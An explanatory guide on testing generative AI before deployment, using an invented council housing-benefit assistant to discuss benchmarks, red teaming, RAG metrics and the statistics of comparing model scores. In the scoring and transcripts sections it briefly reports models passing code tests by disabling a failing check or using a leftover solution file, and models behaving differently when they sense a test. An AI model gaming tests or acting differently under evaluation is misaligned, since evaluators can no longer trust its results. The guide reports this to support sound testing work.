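# Testing generative AI systems before deployment: benchmarks, red teaming and metrics for retrieval-augmented generation

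## What is tested before a generative AI system goes into use

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. Organisations test it before release to learn how well it does its intended task and how it can go wrong. They run standard sets of test questions and stage attacks on the software. If it answers from a collection of documents, they also check which passages it finds and what it writes from them.

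Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's official chatbot in 2024, after its release, and it confidently gave wrong answers, even on high-stakes topics, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The bot's foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and by January 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani was planning to shut it down.

In a smaller, invented example, a local council in the UK wants an assistant on its website to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The council has its own guidance documents. It pays to use an existing language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text) rather than training its own.

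### Why generative output is hard to test

An ordinary benefit calculator has one right output for each input, so a tester can list inputs and check the results. The council's assistant writes sentences, and many different wordings would be acceptable. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) compares a reference summary of the Apollo 11 mission with two other versions. One keeps most of the original wording but wrongly gives Mars as the destination. The other is correct but paraphrases, with "moon rocks" for "lunar samples". ROUGE, a common family of scores that counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, would score the Mars version higher. Testers therefore need to compare meanings, usually by using human readers or a second language model to grade the first model's output.

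A language model can also give different answers to the same question. At each step it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software often picks among the likely ones partly at random. Rudd and colleagues point to other causes, such as chains of several model calls and data sources that return inconsistent material. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. In its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers 22 of those questions, Full Fact found many reliable answers but also a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer. Some of the inconsistency may not be due to chance, because suppliers can update their models within ten weeks. Whatever the cause, a council that asks each test question only once may record a pass even though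 the system would fail when a resident asks the same question later.

Residents with the same problem will also word it differently, and small changes in wording can change the answer. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's website GOV.UK, tested its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in public pilots. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that some users phrased questions in ways the assistant could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. People can word questions in unlimited ways, so any set of test questions is only a sample. It is more useful the closer it is to what residents type.

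### The model and the system around it

The council buys only a model, which is the trained language model as its supplier provides it. It combines the model with its own instructions, documents, search software, filters and web page to make the system that residents use. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, in this case the council. Two councils could buy the same model and end up with assistants of very different quality.

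The council's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds passages in a document collection and gives them to the model to write from. GOV.UK Chat also uses RAG, with models from the AI company Anthropic and guidance published on GOV.UK. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes in some detail how its engineers built each part.

Suppose a resident types, "My son has moved back in, does my housing benefit change?" and the council's guidance calls an adult child at home a "non-dependant". Under this guidance, having a non-dependant at home can reduce the payment by an amount that depends on the child's income, with some exceptions.

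Problems can start with the question itself. The resident has not given the son's age or income, and the system may answer based on assumptions about them. GOV.UK Chat has a routing step at this point, in which a model classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and picks a response from a predefined set. After the pilots, GDS added the ability to ask the user a clarifying question.

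The retriever, which is the search software, runs next. In a typical design, it has already cut the council's documents into passages and turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the question into numbers in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. This works well when questions are phrased in different ways, though GDS reports that some edge cases remain. Here the retriever might match the word "moved" and return pages about changing address, but miss the page on non-dependants.

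The retrieved passages make up the context, which goes to the model with the question. Context can be on the right subject and still be wrong. If last year's rates are still in the collection, every later part may work perfectly and the resident will still get an out-of-date figure. To reduce that risk, GDS filters GOV.UK pages for authoritative, current sources before any search, and keeps each passage with the headings above it.

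The model then writes a draft from the instructions, the context and the question. It may add a statement that no passage supports, such as a weekly deduction it learned from other text in training. GDS instructs its model to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite what it uses.

A filter checks the draft answer before anyone sees it. GOV.UK Chat has a second filter that blocks inappropriate questions before they reach the model. Filters can let bad answers through and block useful ones. Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax and got refusals. On the third attempt, a different message appeared, stating that the response had not met the chatbot's content guidelines. A user who gets this message cannot tell whether the blocked draft was any good.

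The last thing tested is the answer as the resident reads it. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tried GOV.UK Chat on tax questions. In *New GOV.UK chatbot*, the group describes an answer that told the user to check an income threshold, but only after a first line that looked definitive. Someone who read only that line could reach the wrong conclusion.

Most of these faults have the same visible result, a misinformed resident, so GDS tests individual components as well as the whole system. Its tool *govuk-chat-evaluation* runs a dataset of inputs through one component and compares each output with the expected output given in the dataset. The council could test its retriever in the same way by listing the passages that should be returned for each test question. Without such tests, the council may pay for a better model when the fault is an out-of-date document, which a better model will not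 fix.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and RAG metrics

A deployer can compare models with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items scored the same way for every model. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, has released CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of citizens' queries, along with its code and data so that anyone can run it. The council could use such a benchmark to shorten its list of suppliers, but not to make the final choice, because public benchmarks often lack detail about a particular use, and models may have been trained on the test items, as Rudd and colleagues warn. A high score also does not guarantee that the benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure (construct validity) or that the result holds in real use (external validity). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments until March 2026 on draft practices for this kind of test.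 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes red teaming roughly as a way to find out how a system can fail or be exploited. People or programs deliberately try to make the system misbehave so that the deployer can fix the faults before release. A red-teamer working for the council might pose as a resident and try to get help with a false claim, or try to make the assistant insult someone. GDS had specialists from two government bodies, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute, attack GOV.UK Chat. During the pilots, GDS also counted 508 attempts by users to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful response, and its filters and other safeguards stopped all of them. That is encouraging,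 but the count covers only the attacks that users happened to try and that GDS recognised. A planned exercise can look for harder ones.

RAG metrics score the two halves of a system like the council's by measuring whether the retriever found the right passages and whether the answer keeps to them. Tools such as RAGAs calculate several of these scores automatically, with a language model as the grader. One of the best known is faithfulness, the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support. It doesn't measure whether those passages are true, so an answer based on last year's rates could get full marks. It can also miss omissions. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a press report of a GOV.UK Chat answer that left out a threshold and did not ask for the facts needed to apply it. The source may still support every sentence in such an answer.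 GDS treats "groundedness" (keeping to the retrieved content), factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria, which seems the right precaution.

### Testing, monitoring and impact evaluation

A system can move gradually from testing into use. GDS first let 10,136 people try a web version of GOV.UK Chat, and they asked 23,838 questions. It then gave 641 people a version inside the GOV.UK app for four weeks. Accuracy, assessed by subject experts and automated tools together, rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. Many of the answers that GDS marked inaccurate addressed only part of the question. In the weeks after a "soft launch" that followed, more than 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions, and performance matched that of the latest pilot, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

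GDS continues to monitor the live service automatically, flagging possible safety and quality problems for people to review. The council would need something similar, because benefit rates change, staff rewrite documents and residents ask about things the test set doesn't cover. Overall averages can also hide poor accuracy on particular subjects. When LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat on tax alone, it found accuracy below the official 90%, though on much smaller samples. A council whose residents ask about housing benefit should therefore want accuracy measured separately for that subject.

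These tests do not show whether residents are better off. The UK government's *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools*, from the Evaluation Task Force, distinguishes "model evaluation", which checks a tool's quality, safety and accuracy, from impact evaluation, which studies its effect on decisions and outcomes. An assistant could answer accurately but change nothing if residents kept phoning the council as before. It could also make mistakes and still be an improvement on a phone line that made more.

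The Evaluation Task Force favours randomised controlled trials, which decide by chance who gets a tool so that its effect can be separated from other influences. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) lists three ways to do this: randomise who has access, randomise when they get it, or give everyone access and randomise who is encouraged to use it. The third would suit a public website. The council could send a letter about the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its claimants and later compare how many in each half had correctly reported a change of circumstances. It would have to record a baseline before the assistant goes live, because one is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

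### Two frameworks for organising the work

Official frameworks for organising these tests now exist on both sides of the Atlantic. Mibin Boban of GDS wrote the British one, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), for the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of testers from across the public sector. Boban uses "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it, whereas the Evaluation Task Force's "model evaluation" includes the quality of the entire tool. A supplier's "evaluation report" may therefore cover only the model or the entire tool, and readers should check which.

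The framework has eleven principles, a set of quality attributes including fairness, security and accessibility, and a sequence of phases from planning to monitoring. In the planning phase, the council would write down targets, such as the highest error rate it will accept, before seeing any results. The supplier would handle much of the model-training phase. The validation phase ends with a recommendation to release the assistant, release it with conditions, or go back and fix something. Before launch, the council would also check that staff can override the assistant and switch it off.

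Alongside the phases, Boban sets out nine modules of tests, which teams combine according to the kind of AI and the risk. Red teaming fits best in the module on robustness and adversarial testing. For generative AI, the functionality module pairs word-overlap scores such as ROUGE with human review, and the Apollo example is a good reason to rely on the human review.

NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* as a draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The framework is a method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

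The risk consultant Larry Marks lists the four stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. The council might begin with the aim that no resident should lose money through a wrong answer, work out which errors cost money, build and run tests for those errors, and then ask how far the results bear on the decision to launch. NIST gives no standard list of tests that every system must pass, as Marks (2026) points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. In its draft, NIST also warns about Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. A system tuned to do well on a benchmark may do no better in the real world. Marks extends the point to buyers, who still have to ask whether a vendor's impressive benchmark results are evidence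 about the use they have in mind.

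## How a benchmark produces a score, and how certain the score is

A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on which questions the testers ask, how they phrase them and what they count as a right answer. Suppose the council has narrowed its choice to two models, A and B, and wants to know which one answers housing benefit questions better. It will get a percentage for each model and has to work out whether the gap between them shows that one is better.

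Two official guides describe how to run such a test. One is the NIST draft AI 800-2, published on 30 January 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including deployers, and also invited comments from procurement specialists who read test reports. It still seems to be a draft. In early December 2026, the responsible NIST centre's updates page showed no final version, although that page doesn't list the January draft either.

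The other guide is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The Network's UK member, the AI Security Institute (AISI), announced the guide on 23 July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on the NIST draft and adds detail for outside evaluators, but it leaves out the interpretation of results, which the third part of NIST's draft covers.

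### Deciding what to measure

Both guides begin with the purpose of the test, which for the council is to choose a model. The council then has to define the construct, the specific ability it wants to measure. "Gives a correct and complete answer when supplied with the guidance that contains it" is narrow enough to test, while "good at housing benefit" is too vague. The narrower definition also makes clear what the test leaves out, such as finding the guidance or asking a resident for missing facts.

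The Network advises evaluators to measure the parts of an ability separately. The council therefore supplies the right passage with every question. If its retriever picked the passages, a low score might come from the search rather than the model.

Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST's draft describes automated benchmarks as most useful for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. Housing benefit only partly fits this description. A deduction has a right amount, but the amount changes when the rates do, and someone must then update the stored answers. The council may also be tempted to test only what a computer can mark easily. It could end up with 500 questions about weekly amounts and none about what a worried resident should do next.

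A test can be well run and still have the wrong objective. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steer home buyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when testers define what to measure. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA asks NIST to make discrimination an explicit part of the objective in fields such as housing. The council's average accuracy would not show whether disabled residents get worse answers than others. To find out, the council would have to plan for that comparison and include enough suitable questions.

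The council should set its rule for choosing a model in advance, along with its targets. Researchers call this preregistration. For example, the council might decide to buy model A if it is better by more than the margin of error, and otherwise to buy the cheaper model.

### Choosing the questions

The Network suggests starting with a survey of public benchmarks and reading their questions where possible, rather than relying on descriptions. The questions should be varied, and not so easy or so hard that every model gets a similar score. It helps to know how people do on the same questions, because a model that scores 80% is worse than benefit officers if they score 95% but better if they score 75%. Testers also need to consider whether the models might have been trained on the questions.

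Suppose no public benchmark is similar enough, so the council's benefit officers write 500 questions based on old enquiries. They store a correct answer and the relevant passage with each question.

The council will want to try out different instructions to the models, and it must not do so on the questions that produce the final score. If it tried ten equally good prompts on those questions and reported the best result, the winning prompt would owe some of its lead to luck. The Network describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this part of the work. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

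- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

In a small test of 500 questions, these percentages would leave only 100 to 150 for the final score, which would make the score much less certain. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the first two sets usually matters more. The council uses 5 questions for exploration, 95 for tuning and 400 for the final score.

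### Fixing the prompt and settings

The same model can score differently under different instructions or settings. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer in one sentence, which would make it leave out conditions the scorers want to see. Or it might ask for a single letter when the model tends to explain its answer first.

Testers must therefore decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its typical performance. Someone investigating whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know its best, because a determined attacker would keep adjusting the prompt. The council needs to know typical performance, so its test should use the instructions and settings it plans to use on its website. Some tuning is still worthwhile, because results from a prompt that suits A badly would be a poor guide to how A would perform once the council's engineers had improved the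 prompt.

The Network says testers should always score every model's answers the same way, but may obtain those answers differently, such as by using different prompts. A buyer that would adapt the prompt to whichever model it bought can reasonably do so in the test too, as long as it puts equal effort into adapting it for each model.

Several settings need the same care. Temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely words. Setting it to zero makes answers more repeatable but does not remove all variation, partly because of how providers batch requests. Reasoning effort controls how much working a model produces before its answer. More effort generally improves results and costs more, so testing model A at high effort against model B at low effort would partly measure the difference in spending.

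The score also depends on which company runs the model. Two providers can offer the same model with different limits on input length, or one can store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Internet access matters too, Smith reports, because a model might look up the answers, and the council turns it off.

The wording of the prompt affects the score, as does the wording of a resident's question. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools. The agents often coped with technical faults such as a timed-out connection, but could fail when someone rephrased an instruction. The council's models may be less sensitive to wording because answering one question from one passage is a simpler task. The council can check by running several versions of its prompt on the tuning set and reporting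 the range of scores. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives a statistical method for estimating this kind of variation on a small budget, by treating each prompt template as if it were a test question.

### Scoring the answers

Multiple choice is the simplest format to score. The model picks from a few options and a program checks the letter. With four options, guessing gets about 25%, so a score of 40% is only about 15 points above chance. Residents also don't choose from a list of answers, and recognising the right answer may be easier than writing it.

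Exact match compares the model's answer with a stored one, usually after removing differences in capital letters, spaces and punctuation. If the stored answer is "£20", a reply of "20 pounds a week" is right but could be marked wrong. The scoring program needs rules for such cases, and the testers need to check that they don't accept wrong answers.

Program tests are common when a model writes software. The tester runs the model's code on a set of inputs and checks the outputs. The council could use these tests if it wanted a model to write a benefit calculator. The tests catch only the errors that the chosen inputs expose, and models sometimes pass without solving the problem. The Network's examples include disabling a failing check and finding a solution file left in the test environment.

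A rubric lists the criteria for each mark. For the resident whose son has moved back in, full marks might require the answer to explain that the payment could fall, that the amount depends on the son's income, and that the resident should report the change. A person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) applies the rubric. If the council uses an LLM judge, it should compare the judge's marks with its own officers' marks on a representative sample.

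The council scores each answer against a rubric, giving it 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. An answer that misses a required detail therefore gets the same score as one with a dangerous mistake, so the council should list serious errors separately.

### Reading the transcripts

Before the full test, the council runs a few questions to check that everything works. It saves each prompt, answer and mark, along with the model version, the provider and the settings. Without these records, it couldn't repeat the test or explain an odd result six months later.

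People then need to read some of the transcripts, which are the full records of the model's inputs and outputs. A low score might result from refusals, misunderstood instructions or a scoring program that failed to find the answer in a long reply. If the program missed 20 correct answers on a 400-question test, the model's score would be five percentage points too low. NFHA found in its housing test that manual checks were essential, because automated scoring had missed invented content and faults in the prompt template.

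The stored answers can be wrong too. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. An agent that confidently gave the right answer could lose marks and look overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

Models can also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested. The Network asks evaluators to report any sign of this in the transcripts, but a model may react to a clue without mentioning it. Realistic questions contain fewer of these clues.

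For a large test, a second model can search the transcripts for refusals or cheating, as long as people check a sample of its findings. Comparing results on a public benchmark with the developer's published scores is also useful, because a large gap may mean the provider is running the model badly.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose the council has fixed the faults it found, and A gets 344 of the 400 questions right. Its accuracy is 86%. A different set of 400 similar questions would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a test marked right or wrong, it is

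sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For A, this is sqrt(0.86 × 0.14/400), or about 0.017. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval, which is 3.4 percentage points. A's accuracy is therefore 86% plus or minus 3.4 points, or roughly 83% to 89%. If the council repeated the whole exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true accuracy.

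Because n is inside the square root, the council would need four times as many questions to halve the margin. With 100 questions, the margin would be 6.8 points.

The formula works badly when a model gets almost everything right or the test is very short. If a model answered all of 40 questions correctly, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as though the result were certain. But a model that fails 7% of the time would still get a perfect score on 40 questions about once in 20 attempts. Other formulas handle such cases better. None of them corrects for a badly written question or a wrong stored answer, because the interval covers only random variation from sampling.

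### Comparing two models on the same questions

B gets 332 questions right, or 83%, plus or minus 3.7 points. The intervals for A and B overlap, but checking for overlap is a poor way to compare the models because both answered the same questions. A hard question is likely to be hard for both, and the council can remove much of that shared variation by comparing the models question by question.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
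|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A right** | 314 | 30 | 344 |
| **A wrong** | 18 | 38 | 56 |
| **Total** | 332 | 68 | 400 |

The 314 questions that both models got right and the 38 that both got wrong do not favour either model. The difference comes from the 30 that only A got right and the 18 that only B got right. To calculate its standard error, the council gives each question a score of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average is 12/400, or 3 points in A's favour. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

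48/400 − 0.03² = 0.1191

The standard error is sqrt(0.1191/400), or about 1.7 points, which gives a difference of 3 points plus or minus 3.4. The interval, from −0.4 to 6.4, includes zero, so the test does not establish that one model is better than the other. A fair coin tossed 48 times would give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time.

If the council had ignored the pairing and treated the scores as results from two unrelated tests, the margin would have been 5 points. Pairing narrows the margin more when the models agree more often. If A alone had been right on 12 questions and B alone on none, the difference would still have been 3 points, but the margin would have been only 1.7, and the council could have concluded that A was better.

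A could be as much as six points better, so the actual result does not show that the models are equally good. The council would need about 1,040 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gap, assuming the same level of disagreement between the models. The Network recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, when choosing the number of questions. If writing another 640 questions would cost more than a three-point improvement is worth, the council can follow its rule and buy the cheaper model.

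Comparing more models also raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Five models make ten pairs. If the models were all equally good and the ten comparisons were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look like a real difference. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied a statistical correction for this to its main tests and reported its exploratory tests separately.

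### Related questions and repeated runs

These calculations assume that each question is an independent draw. Suppose the officers had instead written five questions about each of 80 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong, so 400 such questions contain less information than 400 unrelated ones.

Statisticians call these groups clusters. When all the clusters have m questions, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the scores of questions in the same cluster. With five questions per passage and an r of 0.5, the factor is 3, and A's margin grows from 3.4 to 5.9 points, as if the test had only 133 independent questions. The council can calculate the standard error without guessing r. It subtracts the average from every score, adds up the results within each passage, and uses those 80 totals. The same method works for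 the differences between A and B. When the council divides the questions into tuning and evaluation sets, it should also keep all five questions about a passage together.

Running the same questions again removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. Suppose A always gets 312 of the 400 questions right, always gets 24 wrong, and gets each of the other 64 right half the time. Its average accuracy is 86%, but its score on a single run depends on luck with those 64. Averaging five runs reduces the effect of that luck and lowers the margin from 3.4 to 2.9 points. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave the margin at about 2.8, because the council would still have only 400 questions. Treating five runs as 2,000 separate questions would give a margin of 1.5 points, which is much too small.

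Testers can combine repeated runs in different ways, and the choice can change the score a lot. In the same example, A would score 93.5% if the council counted a question as right when at least one of five attempts succeeded, and 78.5% if it required all five to succeed. The first measure, called pass@5, makes sense for a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but a resident usually gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right.

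The Princeton University researchers argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. Repeated failures on the same tasks are easier to fix because engineers know where to look. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, the researchers found that accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models may have changed that pattern.

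Five trials per task may also be enough for some detailed estimates. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* describes a model of how success rates vary from task to task. The model's estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and on similar questions

The margin in the repeated-runs example depends on what the council wants to know. If it cares only about these 400 questions, their selection adds no uncertainty, and the only uncertainty comes from the 64 answers that vary between runs. A's margin is then 2 points after one run and 0.9 points after five. If the 400 questions represent a larger set, the margin after five runs is 2.9 points.

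*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formalises this distinction, calling the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. The council needs generalised accuracy, because residents will not type its test questions word for word. But generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, so a narrow interval won't help if residents write very differently from the officers.

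Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a range of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that the usual simple formula gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider set of questions. With enough runs, the council might likewise establish that A beats B on its 400 questions and still not know which is better on similar ones.

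The report's main proposal is to use generalised linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. In a simple version, the chance of a right answer depends on the ability of the language model minus the difficulty of the question:

log(P/(1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

Here P is the probability of a right answer. If the ability is 2, P is 88% when the difficulty is 0 and 50% when the difficulty is 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimates how spread out they are. Averaging P over that distribution then gives the generalised accuracy. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* used the same kind of method, with a separate random term for each prompt because its data included repeated answers to the same prompts.

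On GPQA-Diamond, mixed models gave similar accuracy figures to the simpler methods, but narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, which testers should check. For comparing two AI models on a single run, the paired calculation is easier to explain and probably enough. Mixed models are more useful for comparisons with many AI models, repeated runs and several groups of questions.

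These estimates can also help testers find problems in the benchmark. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. The labels may be inaccurate, or different things may be hard for people and for models. The council could use the estimates to choose questions for its officers to check, starting with any that almost every model gets wrong.

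A mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation across repeated answers to the same question. NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent when they repeated a question on the table task, but their performance varied more from one question to another. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If the council saw consistent results on repeated questions but large differences between questions, it could look for the topics that cause trouble and rewrite the guidance on them. If results varied when the same question was repeated, it might try a lower temperature or a clearer prompt and then rerun the tuning questions.

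## What benchmark scores do and do not predict

Suppose a supplier advertises that its model scores 92% on a public benchmark of questions about government services. The council wants to know whether its assistant will give about nine residents in ten the right answer, but the score's margin of error accounts only for chance.

For that to follow, the score must reflect ability rather than memorised answers or bad marking. The test also needs construct validity, meaning that a test of applying benefit rules should reward exactly that skill. It needs external validity too, meaning that the result should hold when residents type their own questions into the finished system. A test can have construct validity without external validity. For example, a driving theory test may measure knowledge of the Highway Code very well without predicting well who can park.

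### Saturation

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while some of them still fail its tasks. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. At the start of 2025 the best score was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3 model. By the end of the year it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most.

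If a model scores 94% on a benchmark, a better model can score at most six points higher. On a 400-question test, that is 24 questions, and a few badly written ones among them could change the order of the top models. If three models scored 93%, 94% and 95%, the council would learn that all three could do this kind of work, but almost nothing about which did it best.

A saturated benchmark may still have measured a real ability. In mathematics, rising benchmark scores were a sign of ability that carried over to research. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Before these results, Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

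A benchmark that saturates because it is easy is a greater risk to the council. If every model gets 97% on questions like "What is housing benefit?", the council can't tell from the scores how any of them would handle a claimant with irregular wages and a lodger.

### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of the fault, and writes a fix. It succeeds if the fixed code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three expert engineers checking each one. Suppliers soon quoted the scores widely.

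OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal when it was new, but later the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

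The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500, enough to account for much of the gap between 80.9% and a perfect score. Three experts had already checked each problem and missed these faults. The council's benefit officers, who are writing 500 questions alongside their other work, will make mistakes too.

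Faulty questions may distort models' scores more than their rankings. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath's main tiers, and scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. When a stored answer is wrong, every model usually loses the same mark. The error therefore casts more doubt on a claim that a model gets 60% of questions right than on a claim that one model beats another, at least until the best models are all close to the maximum score.

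### Contamination

A second problem with SWE-bench Verified was that its bugs and their fixes come from public code, which many suppliers use to train their models. A model can score well by recalling answers if its training data includes test items or close copies of them.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three other models (its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview). GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to elicit details that the tested model could have learned only in training, and a separate model graded how much it elicited. Each tested model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only the problem's identification code.

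Contamination also made the faulty tests more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the software's release notes. On problems like this, a model could write a good fix and still fail because it had not seen the project before.

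Testers who prove that a model saw some of a benchmark's questions during training still do not know how much this raised its score. They can get a rough estimate by writing new questions of similar difficulty and checking whether the model scores lower on them.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions with their answers. Learning the housing benefit rules from GOV.UK is acceptable, like a student reading the textbook. The ODI's CitizenQuery-UK is open to contamination because its data are public, but this also lets the council read the questions and judge whether they are any good.

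### Selective reporting

A supplier can mislead buyers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it has ten equally good versions of a model, and any two of them disagree on a 400-question test as often as models A and B did. By luck alone, the highest-scoring version would score nearly two points above the typical one on average. If the supplier publishes only that score, the usual margin of error will not correct for the selection. A leaderboard, which is a public table of models ranked by score, has the same weakness if suppliers can try many versions privately and list the best.

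Suppliers also choose which benchmarks to report. OpenAI gave good reasons for now recommending SWE-bench Pro, where it found contamination to be rarer and less severe. But when one supplier changes benchmarks and another does not, buyers have fewer scores to compare. It helps to ask a supplier how many versions it tested and which results it left out.

### Measuring the wrong ability

A benchmark can have correct answers, no contamination and full reporting, and still measure the wrong thing. NFHA argues that existing benchmarks were never designed to find the kinds of discrimination AI can produce in regulated fields like housing. These include steering buyers towards or away from particular areas, and treating people differently because of something closely related to race, such as where they live. A model may get a good fairness score because the test includes no such cases.

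Many benchmarks of public-service questions give the model only a question, so they partly measure what it learned in training. The council's assistant will be given passages from the council's guidance and has to apply them. A model that recalls its training data very well might do well on the benchmark but still answer from that data when a passage contradicts it, for example by giving last year's deduction rate.

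Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. Researchers led from Oxford tested whether a high score means that a model can give good medical advice.

### The medical advice study

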